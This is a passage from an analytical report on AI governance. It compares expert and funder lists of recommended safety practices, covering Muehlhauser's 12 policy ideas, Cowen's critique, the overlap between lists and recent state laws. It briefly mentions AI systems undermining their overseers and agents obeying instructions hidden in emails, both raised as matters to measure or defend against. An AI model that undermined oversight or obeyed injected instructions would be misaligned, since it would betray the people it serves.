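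The second grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is only half as cost-effective as the first. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected benefit would be zero. A funder with a minimum standard for cost-effectiveness may therefore reject a policy that most of its staff think would help.

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field and found "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm, possibly less than a few years earlier. ("Longtermist" work is motivated by concern for the very long-run future.) The people he spoke with also disagreed about more basic matters, including whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

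This was one of three obstacles that kept Muehlhauser from spending money as quickly as he wanted. The second was a shortage of people who shared the funder's concerns. He estimated that only a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of those had the right skills. The third was that research projects to clarify the goals were hard to define for researchers who weren't thinking about the long-run future themselves.

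Open Philanthropy instead paid for research on how AI might develop, scholarships and career advice, and training for officials. It also supported a few goals that its staff had come to consider worthwhile, including better methods for gaining high confidence that an AI system is safe. Muehlhauser advised individuals to build credibility and experience before a possible "crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions about AI. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came before 2100.

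In a footnote to the same post, he came closer to a list of company practices, giving 17 possible layers of protection for high-stakes AI projects, including secure hardware for storing models, background checks, whistleblowing policies and automatic fail-safes. He offered these as examples of how AI developers could apply the principle of defence in depth, which he recommended studying. He didn't claim that anyone had agreed on them.

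### The survey of 53 intermediate goals

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, cheaper malaria vaccines would be an intermediate goal.

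Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and suggested other goals. They also described their "theory of victory", a high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI well, and estimated how likely an AI catastrophe was and when transformative AI would arrive. Asking about funding is closer to a grantmaker's decision than asking whether AI labs "should" do something, but respondents could still favor funding one goal without having to take the money from another.

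The public announcement doesn't name the best- and worst-supported goals. Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder, and readers first had to request access, which the team usually granted within a day. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had reached its sharing limit after so many requests. Readers must still follow its policy on sharing the results.

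These restrictions make the survey less useful as a consensus list. A funder can use the scores privately to choose grants, but it is harder for a legislator to cite them or a critic to dispute them in public. Other lists may also have drawn on the results without readers being able to tell.

The survey also soon became dated. One of its authors noted that the team had finished before the release of ChatGPT, which opened up new political opportunities, and that later readers might find "odd omissions". The same author still considered it a good overview for people who already knew the basics, and said two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. The team considered repeating the survey in a year or two but doesn't appear to have published a second one. Rethink Priorities later commissioned *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a review of 34 areas of AI safety work and 77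 organisations, to find neglected opportunities. It gives only the views of its author, Michael Dickens, so it isn't evidence of whether the 107 respondents or their colleagues have changed their minds.

### Muehlhauser's 12 ideas for US policy

In April 2023, two years after finding little consensus, Muehlhauser published an unranked list of 12 policies that he tentatively thought would improve the outcome of transformative AI. He wrote that much had changed and people had been asking him for such ideas since the recent advances in AI.

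1. *Export controls on software.* The government would control exports of frontier models to any country, so that fewer people could obtain the most dangerous ones. The rule might cover models trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023. It would also restrict some access through APIs, because a rival could use a model's answers to train a smaller model that performs about as well.
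2. *Security features in advanced chips.* These could show whether a chip's owner was following the rules, limit how many chips work together, or shut chips down remotely in an emergency. Manufacturers could add some features to existing chips through software updates, but features in the silicon would be harder to tamper with.
3. *Tracking of chips and licences for large clusters.* A developer needs a great many advanced chips in one place to train a frontier model at a reasonable cost. If the government knew where they were, companies would find it harder to avoid other rules by using undeclared computing power.
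4. *Licences to develop frontier models.* The government would learn about potentially dangerous projects and have more control over how far the models spread.
5. *Information security requirements.* Developers would have to protect frontier models against hackers, intruders and disloyal staff, including during training.
6. *Tests and evaluations.* Frontier models would have to pass especially strict safety tests, some of them carried out by an independent auditor.
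7. *Funding for particular kinds of safety research.* The money would go to alignment, interpretability and model evaluation. Muehlhauser warned that a loosely defined programme could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control.
8. *Funding for defensive security research.* Better defences would make models harder to steal. He thought that even broad funding would help here.
9. *A narrow exemption from antitrust law.* Competing developers would probably cooperate more on safety and security if the law clearly allowed it.
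10. *Incident reporting.* Regulators would learn where the dangers were and could adapt quickly. Companies could report many incidents confidentially, which might make them more willing to admit near misses.
11. *Clearer liability.* Developers who expected to pay for physical or financial harm, including harm due to careless security, would have more reason to invest in safety. Muehlhauser particularly wanted rules for models that carry out actions.
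12. *Ways to shut down large clusters quickly.* One option is a power switch with no network connection, which a hacker couldn't disable from a distance. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centres had no such switch, and the lack of one had made a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg worse.

Several of the ideas depend on each other. Muehlhauser thought that security requirements would be hard to enforce without licences for models, and that companies could evade the system if nobody tracked the chips. An expert who supports the security requirements but rejects licensing may therefore be supporting requirements that wouldn't work. Surveys in which people rate each measure separately don't reveal such problems.

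He thought that none of the ideas on his list had received enough scrutiny, that none was detailed enough to implement immediately, and that any of them could do more harm than good. He also based them on the assumption that AI posed a plausible and urgent risk to human existence. He didn't give most of his reasons and wrote that the post "shouldn't" convince anyone. But he did explain that he favoured ambitious regulation, despite believing that the United States generally regulates too much, because about half of the experts who had answered a survey on AI saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

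Muehlhauser was also on Anthropic's board at the time. He disclosed this in a footnote and added that he held no shares and was not paid for the role. Licences, audits and liability would have created work and costs for Anthropic. But licences can also protect established companies from new competitors, and an antitrust exemption would mostly benefit the leading developers. His board seat is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but he gives so few that this is difficult.

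### What Muehlhauser left out

Muehlhauser's omissions show more of his reasoning than the list itself. He left out five kinds of policy on purpose.

| Policy | Why he left it out |
|---|---|
| Export controls on hardware | The United States already had major controls, with advantages and disadvantages. They might be needed to make some of his 12 ideas work. |
| Subsidies for US chip factories and AI research | He expected them to do slightly more harm than good, because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. |
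| Rules whose only benefit is to slow AI down | He preferred policies that reduce risk directly as well, and thought it more important to be able to slow AI during the most dangerous period. |
| New global agreements or institutions | The world needs global regulation, but he had seen no proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. |
| A national research cloud | It would speed up AI research and increase the number of people able to train dangerously large models. |

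Subsidies are a good example of a policy that could either help or do harm. He had weakly favoured them a year earlier but changed his mind, and he said more analysis could change it again. He was also unsure about letting in more skilled immigrants. Doing so would move talent to the United States without creating more of it, but the immigrants might advance AI faster there than they would have at home.

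Muehlhauser's example of a rule that only slows AI down was a law that would stop developers from relying on "fair use", an exception in US copyright law, to train language models on other people's work. He wrote that some such rules might be worthwhile, but he hadn't made them a priority. He wanted global rules to start with the United States, which would then persuade other countries to join, as it had with its October 2022 export controls.

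### Tyler Cowen's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the 12 ideas the same month on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), and criticized several of them. He could accept some if regulators applied them generously, and noted that new iPhones also need official approval and that this hasn't held them back much. For the licences, security rules and tests, he asked how strict the standard would be and who would decide. Muehlhauser's list doesn't answer these questions, as his own caveat about missing detail implies.

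Cowen objected most strongly to security features in chips, which he saw as a plan for "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers. He expected the policy to drive computing underground, and asked whether he would still be allowed to bring in a computer from Mexico. This overstates the proposal, which covered cutting-edge chips, not ordinary computers. But chips that are cutting-edge today may become ordinary, so the government would have to keep updating the definition or the monitoring would gradually spread. Being able to switch off chips remotely would also give officials considerable power, whoever owns the chips.

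He also opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm, and complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list. The second complaint is partly fair, since the justification Muehlhauser gave in the post was a survey of expert opinion. But that doesn't mean governments should wait for a model, because they often have to act on expert judgement when a technology is too new for good data.

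Finally, Cowen asked why Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations but left government subsidies for AI alone. If AI was so dangerous, he joked, the United States could ban Canadians, who are known for their contributions to the field, or stop all skilled immigration. Muehlhauser had discussed both subsidies and skilled immigration in his footnote on omitted policies, which Cowen's repost didn't include. The footnote answers only part of the criticism, because although Muehlhauser expected subsidies to do slight harm, none of his 12 ideas would have ended existing ones. He doesn't appear to have replied in public.

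Cowen's *New Laws to Regulate AI Would Be Premature* (October 2023) argued against licences that require developers to prove their AI is very unlikely to cause harm. He wrote that AI has too many uses for anyone to predict, and that some harms are the fault of users. He also thought similar demands would have been unwise in the early days of the printing press, and that licensing tends to turn into bureaucratic or political squabbling. These arguments are stronger against the safety cases that Bengio and colleagues recommend than against Muehlhauser's licences, which were mainly meant to let the government know who was building what.

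### From policy ideas to grants

A foundation can pay people to work out how a government might license models or pass a liability law, though it can't do either itself. Muehlhauser's favourite precedent dates from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and its nuclear weapons were at risk of theft. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a group of researchers, who presented their report to the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a law, drafted with the researchers' help, that had paid to dismantle more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013.

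In July 2024, Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals (RFP) covering six areas of AI governance and policy (Hazell 2024, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*).

| Area | Examples of work the funder wanted |
|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Model evaluations, security for models, ways to monitor computing power |
| Policy development | Government policies in enough detail for officials to debate and implement |
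| Frontier company policy | Red lines, if-then commitments, incident reporting, third-party audits |
| International governance | Ways for major countries to cooperate |
| Law | Liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI legislation |
| Strategic analysis | Forecasts, and studies of how AI could cause a catastrophe |

Muehlhauser had admitted that his own list lacked detail, and policy development addresses that weakness. The funder was also willing to pay for research arguing that a policy was unworkable or unwise. That is sensible if its staff are as uncertain as he was, though researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to criticise policies the funder favours.

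According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, staff judged applications by the plan for reducing catastrophic risk, the applicants' record and judgement, and the project's possible harms, cost-effectiveness and size. First grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year, for one or two years. More than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about promising applications, so Coefficient Giving's priorities could also influence where they gave.

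The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for critical gaps themselves and less on this call. The six areas are a good guide to what it wanted to fund in 2024 and 2025. Its priorities for 2026 are harder for outsiders to see, because staff who seek out projects don't need to publish a list first.

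Coefficient Giving has also started to fund work on less extreme effects of AI. In a call open until 21 August 2026, it offered $10 million to $30 million for research on health and prosperity in a world that AI has transformed. Example topics in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) include how global health funders should change their priorities and how poorer countries could cope with disruption to jobs. The call excluded new AI tools for health. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, work on extinction and similar threats belongs to a separate fund, Navigating Transformative AI.

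### What other funders want

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for donors and people seeking grants, estimates how much each funder spends on AI safety. Its figures are often best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, governance and training |
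| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly advice to large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly the risk of human extinction |
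| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

If these estimates are roughly right, Coefficient Giving will provide more than half of the money that the funders in the bulletin give in 2026. So, at least to an organisation that needs a grant, its staff's opinions matter far more than those of 107 survey respondents.

The clearest list of policies from another funder comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the bulletin, he wants to restrict AI through data centre certificates, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to support hardware controls and good uses of AI, such as in healthcare. Muehlhauser also proposed liability, off-switches and hardware controls. But because Tallinn wants speed limits, he seems to care more about slowing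 AI now, which Muehlhauser had made a lower priority.

EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, has a different view of what is missing. In 2026 it announced the closure of its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017, and opened a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund began with about $1 million and mainly supports technical safety and AI governance, typically with grants below $150,000. Its staff expect people who have become rich from AI to give away enormous sums soon, and worry that there won't be enough organisations to use the money well, so the fund wants to help people start new ones. Karnofsky also saw a shortage of capable people in 2021, but thought that more money could do little about it.

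Some funders start from other values. The European AI & Society Fund plans to support experts and campaigners for social justice who want to redirect AI, hold companies to account and challenge "the powerful interests that dominate AI's trajectory". Its *Strategy 2026-2030* also calls for funding free of corporate ties. A donor with this view might well support strict rules for AI companies, but more to limit the companies' power over society than to prevent human extinction.

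### What does a grant show about a funder's beliefs?

Grants show what funders will pay for, which survey scores don't. A foundation that gives $2 million to one project can't give that money to another, so it has to choose between good ideas.

A funder's list doesn't include a measure of agreement, so readers can't tell whether most staff supported a priority or one senior person insisted on it. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its AI staff disagree with each other on many points, but its call for proposals doesn't show where. A list from a funder with one main donor may represent the views of very few people, even if the funder has a lot of money.

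Spending is also an imperfect measure of priorities. According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI governance used to vary greatly with how much time its staff had and which opportunities they found. Some actions are also cheaper than others. A few lawyers can draft a liability bill for much less than it costs to run experiments on large models, so a small grant for the bill doesn't mean the funder thinks it less important. Some grants are secret.

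A grant doesn't show that the funder expects the project to succeed. Open Philanthropy practised what it calls "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes make up for many failures, and EA Funds expects most of its new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing. Such a funder may support a project that it thinks has only a one-in-ten chance of working, if success would matter enough. An expert with the same opinion of the project would probably say in a survey that it was unlikely to reduce the risk.

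## Which recommendations recur across the lists, and how independent are the lists?

Tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, information security and more safety research appear on all five of the main lists compared below. Incident reporting appears on almost as many. Licences for developers, legal liability and whistleblower protection appear on only two lists each. The five lists are not independent, because several people worked on more than one of them and some include items taken from earlier lists.

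### Which practices appear on which lists?

The table covers the 2023 and 2024 surveys of safety practices, the *Science* paper, the 2026 Singapore report and Muehlhauser's 12 ideas. For the surveys, "recommended" means a majority of respondents supported the item. For the 2024 survey, a majority for any one of the four risks is enough. "Future systems" means the *Science* paper recommends that governments be ready to impose the measure on exceptionally capable future systems. "For agents" means the Singapore companion report recommends the practice for AI agents.

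| Practice | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | *Science* paper | Singapore 2026 | Muehlhauser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | For agents | Absent |
| Dangerous capability evaluation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | For agents | Recommended |
| Third-party audit | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | For agents | Recommended |
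| Incident reporting | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Research topic | Recommended |
| Information security | Recommended | Recommended | Future systems | For agents | Recommended |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
| Liability | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Absent | Recommended |
| Licensing | Absent | Absent | Future systems | Absent | Recommended |
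| Tracking of computing power | Recommended | No majority | Recommended | Research topic | Recommended |
| Pausing development | Recommended | Recommended | Future systems | Absent | Absent |
| Emergency shutdown | Recommended | Absent | Absent | For agents | Recommended |
| More safety research | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The 2023 statement on computing power was only that labs should register large training runs with a state actor. Respondents in 2024 rated the same idea, and fewer than half expected it to reduce any of the four risks. They also rated emergency drills, which are not the same as a way to switch a system off. Muehlhauser asked for strict safety tests without naming dangerous capabilities or risk assessments, and the table lists him under dangerous capabilities but not risk assessments.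 In both surveys, the item on safety research concerned the share of a company's staff (and in 2024 also its computing power) that should go to safety, not the share of its money.

### Finding dangers and stopping companies

Almost every list recommends practices that help people find out about a danger, but practices that allow someone to stop a company are rarer or come with conditions. One likely reason is that supporting inspection commits people to less. Someone who believes that today's models are safe can welcome an audit, expecting the models to pass, but a licensing requirement gives a government the power to refuse permission.

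The format of the lists probably matters at least as much. Both surveys asked what developers should do, but licensing and liability law are up to governments. The Singapore report excludes research on AI policy. Licensing and liability could easily have appeared on the other two lists, and both lists include both measures. Counting them as "two lists out of five" therefore understates their popularity among people who were free to propose them. The two lists differ on timing. Muehlhauser wanted licences for frontier models in 2023, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to prepare to license more capable systems later.

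A company can adopt whistleblower protection by itself, so format can't explain the gaps in how the lists cover it. The 2023 paper left it out. Uuk and colleagues included it, citing the 2023 paper as one of two sources, and it was one of their respondents' most popular choices.

Three lists mention pausing, but they differ on who decides. In the 2023 survey, the lab would pause after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In the 2024 survey, a third party such as a regulator or standards body would set the limit in advance, and the company would have to be ready to stop at once. Bengio and colleagues would give governments the power to decide. None of the five lists recommends an immediate halt to all frontier development or a fixed ceiling on computing power. The closest recommendations to a ceiling are the 2023 survey's statement that labs should scale up gradually and Muehlhauser's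 proposal to license large clusters of chips.

Information security appears on every list but means different things. In the surveys and Muehlhauser's list, it mostly means preventing the theft of a model. The Singapore companion report deals with attackers who take over an agent and use its access to a company's files or accounts. Protecting a model from theft does not stop an agent built on it from obeying instructions hidden in an email.

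### The MIT review of 13 documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The researchers extracted every action that an organisation could take to reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk from AI, and sorted all but 16 of the 831 actions into four categories and 23 subcategories.

The largest category, with 295 actions, was operational processes, such as testing, monitoring and handling incidents. It was also present in all 13 documents. The most common subcategories were:

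- testing and auditing (127 actions)
- risk management (125)
- data governance (57)
- monitoring after deployment (50)
- disclosure of risks (44).

Testing, auditing and risk management together make up 30% of the total, which fits the pattern in the table. But the total counts proposals rather than the people who support them, so a document that divides testing into ten steps adds ten times as much as one that simply recommends "thorough testing". The researchers warn that how often a practice is proposed doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how often organisations adopt it.

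They also found that "risk management" covered a wide range of actions, from a formal method of analysing hazards to extra checks when buying an AI system. They worry that an organisation could do almost anything about risk and claim to be managing it. Lists that all recommend risk management may therefore still disagree about what to do.

Aligning models with human goals and values was one of the least mentioned subcategories, although the researchers consider it fundamental to preventing catastrophe. Perhaps the documents' writers saw alignment as a problem for researchers rather than a procedure that a company can adopt. If so, counting recommended procedures will always make alignment look unimportant.

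The team had planned to rely heavily on AI assistants to extract actions from the documents, but the assistants missed some, merged others and occasionally invented new ones. The team then went through the documents by hand and reviewed every classification.

The review isn't an independent check on the lists in the table, because the 13 documents include both surveys. They also include the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, and a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, where three of the 2024 survey's six authors worked. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found some of the documents by following references, which favours documents whose authors already cite each other.

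### Practices that have become more prominent

In the 2023 survey, the statement that labs should treat internal deployments like external ones had one of the lowest scores (about 1.0). By 2026, models used only inside a company had become a much bigger concern. Singapore AISI reports that developers use their most capable models internally first, throughout the company and without outside oversight. These models help develop their successors and run safety tests.

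The Singapore contributors want secure systems for telling outside authorities about internal uses once a model crosses a legal threshold. They also want ways to measure how much AI research is done by AI, such as how work is divided between people and machines and how often an AI system undermines its overseers. These are research topics, so the contributors haven't agreed that companies must accept such scrutiny. The change may also have come more from events than from argument. An internal model that helps with some code is less worrying than one that helps build and test the next model.

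Support for tracking computing power has followed a similar course. Registering large training runs got lukewarm support in 2023 and no majority in 2024. The 2026 Singapore contributors nevertheless recommend research on monitoring cloud computing and chips, partly because monitoring could help countries check that others are keeping an agreement. Chips could produce trustworthy records of who is running what, and where. People who saw little point in registering training runs with a government in 2023 might see more value in records that rivals can verify.

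### People and institutions behind several lists

Jonas Schuett led both the 2023 survey and the thresholds survey. Noemi Dreksler was second author of the 2023 survey and co-wrote the 2024 one. Tim Schreier, who also co-wrote the 2024 survey, contributed to the 2026 Singapore report.

The *Science* paper and the Singapore report have the most contributors in common. Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee had co-written the *Science* paper: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song, Tegan Maharaj, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. Sören Mindermann, another co-author of the paper, was one of the three lead writers in Singapore. Four of these people also started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so the similarity between the Dialogues' statements and the *Science* paper is unsurprising.

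A few institutions also appear repeatedly. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2017 Asilomar conference, employed half of the 2024 survey's authors, and is listed as the affiliation of seven people in the 2026 Singapore report. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, also funds AI safety work himself. The Centre for the Governance of AI ran the 2023 survey, was Dreksler's employer for the 2024 survey, and had a researcher among the Singapore contributors. Uuk and colleagues refined their list of measures at a workshop during a conference held by Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

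The lists may also be linked by funding. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, which has probably funded at least one of the other organisations behind these lists. A shared funder can make the lists less independent by choosing to support people whose views it already finds sensible, even if it doesn't dictate their conclusions.

When the same recommendation appears in five places, some of the same people put it there. This overlap isn't improper, since people who worry about a problem tend to join several projects about it, and an experienced survey researcher is an obvious person to ask for help with the next survey.

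### How items travel from list to list

Uuk and colleagues name the sources of each measure, so readers can trace the list's origins. They cite the 2023 survey for 15 of the 27 measures, and it is the only source for three: registering large training runs, telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions, and devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety. The survey is a source for five of the eight priority measures, including audits, incident reporting and pre-deployment risk assessments. Uuk and colleagues also cite a 2023 UK government paper for 15 measures.

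The 2023 team took some of its statements from what AI companies were already doing or planning. A practice could therefore start at a company, enter the 2023 survey, pass into the 2024 survey and appear twice in the MIT database. Bengio and colleagues also cite the 2023 survey, and the Singapore organisers drew on the *Science* paper for their first edition. Muehlhauser wrote that none of his 12 ideas was original to him.

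However, respondents to a later survey may not support an item copied from an earlier one. The 2024 survey took registration of large training runs solely from the 2023 survey, and most of the new respondents did not expect it to work. The scores are therefore better evidence of agreement than an item's presence on both lists.

The two groups of respondents were also quite different. Twenty-five of the 51 people surveyed in 2023 worked at AGI labs, but only six of the 76 in 2024 worked in industry, and many of the 2024 respondents specialised in subjects such as elections, discrimination or weapons of mass destruction. The answers were anonymous, so nobody outside the two teams can count the people who answered both surveys. But unless some had changed jobs, at least 19 of the lab employees from 2023 can't have answered the 2024 survey. Both groups strongly supported audits and incident reporting,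 which is probably the best evidence of independent agreement on any of these lists.

Borrowing between lists is more of a problem for the ideas they leave out than for those they include. If the first list leaves out a good idea by oversight, a later list based on it may leave it out too.

### Why overlapping panels count for less

Suppose five panels, each with 40 experts, vote on a proposal. If nobody sits on more than one panel, 200 people have voted. If 20 people sit on all five panels and the other 20 members of each panel sit on no other, only 20 + (5 × 20) = 120 people have voted.

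Suppose five panels of 40 people share the same 20 members, and the other 20 people on each panel serve on no other. If the shared members all support a proposal and the others on each panel split evenly, each panel reports 75% support. But only 70 of the 120 people support the proposal, which is 58%. The five matching results look like stronger confirmation than they are because each one counts the same 20 supporters.

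The combined result is also less precise than the number of people suggests, because it counts each regular five times. Each regular has a weight of 5/200 (0.025) in the average of the five panels, and each other member a weight of 1/200 (0.005). Statisticians find the effective number of people by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights:

1 / (20 × 0.025² + 100 × 0.005²) = 1 / 0.015 ≈ 67

So the five panels together provide about as much information as one panel of 67 people whose opinions all count equally. This is more than a single panel of 40 would provide, but much less than a panel of 200 would.

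The calculation assumes that people form their opinions independently, which overstates their independence. Two experts who never sit on the same panel may have read the same papers, studied under the same professor or applied to the same funder. The calculation also can't give the effective size of the real lists, because their known overlap is mainly among authors and organisers, who influence which items experts see and how a text is worded, not among survey respondents.

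### Who is missing?

Most of the lists had few contributors from outside Europe and North America. In the 2024 survey, 67 of the 76 respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The *Science* paper had 25 authors, of whom four worked at Chinese institutions and none gave an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The 2026 Singapore report had a wider range of contributors, including an official from India's electronics ministry and a member of the UN Development Programme. Even so, its contributors point out that billions of people who don't use generative AI, or even the internet, have no part in the conversation.

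Several professions are also thinly represented. The 2023 team wanted future surveys to include people who study organisations, the social effects of technology, and how people use computers. This gap matters for practices that depend on human behaviour. For example, judging whether employees will report a danger to their managers requires knowledge of companies more than of AI.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also noticed that most of the 13 documents are about companies that develop or deploy the most advanced AI. The documents contain much less advice for large firms that buy AI systems, for regulators, or for people who have to deal with someone else's AI, such as a customer who has to return a faulty product through a chatbot.

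People who doubt that AI poses extreme risks are probably also scarce, because several list makers sought specialists in those risks. Skeptics might support incident reporting but see little reason to prepare for a halt in development.

### A case for different priorities

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this leads to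 superintelligence.

Their priorities are to reform institutions and to make society more resilient, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence against risks from AI. Most of the lists include little about resilience. All 27 measures in the 2024 survey were for AI developers, which excluded anything hospitals, banks or power companies might do. Bengio and colleagues included resilience as one of nine research problems, and the Singapore contributors did not give it a chapter until 2026.

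This position doesn't require removing anything from the table. Audits and incident reports would also be useful to reformed institutions, and Bommasani himself co-wrote the 2024 survey. The disagreement is mostly about what deserves attention first. If organisations take years to adopt new AI, they have time to prepare for it, and that preparation may achieve more than another test of the model. If a model could cause a catastrophe before its release or within weeks of it, controls on the developer matter more.

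### Is a small circle unavoidable?

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* defends its survey sample by pointing out that this is a "relatively small field". The field's size can also explain the overlap between lists. In 2023, few people had tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or knew from experience how a company decides to release one. Any well-informed list had to draw on these people, and a list that left them out to be more independent would probably have been worse.

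This is a good defence of the people who made the lists, but it doesn't make the lists more independent. If the people consulted repeatedly share a mistaken belief, all the lists may repeat it, even if the organisers had nobody better to ask.

The reply has also become weaker over time. Later teams invited many more people: 303 for the 2024 survey, 379 for the thresholds survey and 515 for the survey of research priorities. Part of the increase comes from broader definitions of expertise, but broadening the definition is also a way to find people who don't already work together.

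The reply works best for technical questions, such as whether users can remove a safeguard from an open-weight model. Knowledge of AI qualifies people less well to decide how much risk a society should accept, or how much power to give a licensing authority. Someone who has spent a career approving medicines or aircraft may know more than most AI researchers about how such an authority fails.

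## Which of the recommended practices have become law or company policy?

By December 2026, California law required AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, and Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028. Neither these state laws nor the EU's rules require a government to approve a frontier model before its release. Five leading developers publish safety frameworks, but four have weakened earlier promises to pause.

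California's SB 53 (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties in the Illinois act start a year later. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on the few providers of the most advanced models. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply.

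| Practice | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 days for the worst infrastructure failures |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside scrutiny | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside tests of models, with exemptions |
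| Registration of developers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the state laws probably rely more on publicity than on fines to make developers comply.

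### Risk assessments and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies each promised to publish one before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

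The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the newest scorecard of company practice, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them had made the Seoul promises. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in 2024) still had no full framework more than a year after the deadline.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Bengio and colleagues had recommended voluntary if-then commitments as a stopgap until regulation was complete. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established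 a lasting alternative.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, the highest grade for safety frameworks was a B-, and two companies got an F. Reviewers complained that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear account of who makes decisions. The seven reviewers are independent of the companies, but some contributed to the consensus lists. Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj co-wrote the *Science* paper, and Robert Trager answered the 2023 survey. The index therefore partly measures how far companies have done what these people already recommended.

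The state laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It can also change the framework, so it could legally drop a promise to pause, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

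A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. Many companies already do this in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, and a system card can meet the laws' requirement.

Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Assessing risks before internal use was among the least popular practices in the 2023 survey, but it appears in all three laws, unlike some practices with much higher scores.

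The definition of a frontier model may be the weakest part of these laws. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is exempt from the duties that come with releasing a frontier model, however capable it is. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests this is already a practical problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition.

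### Incident reporting

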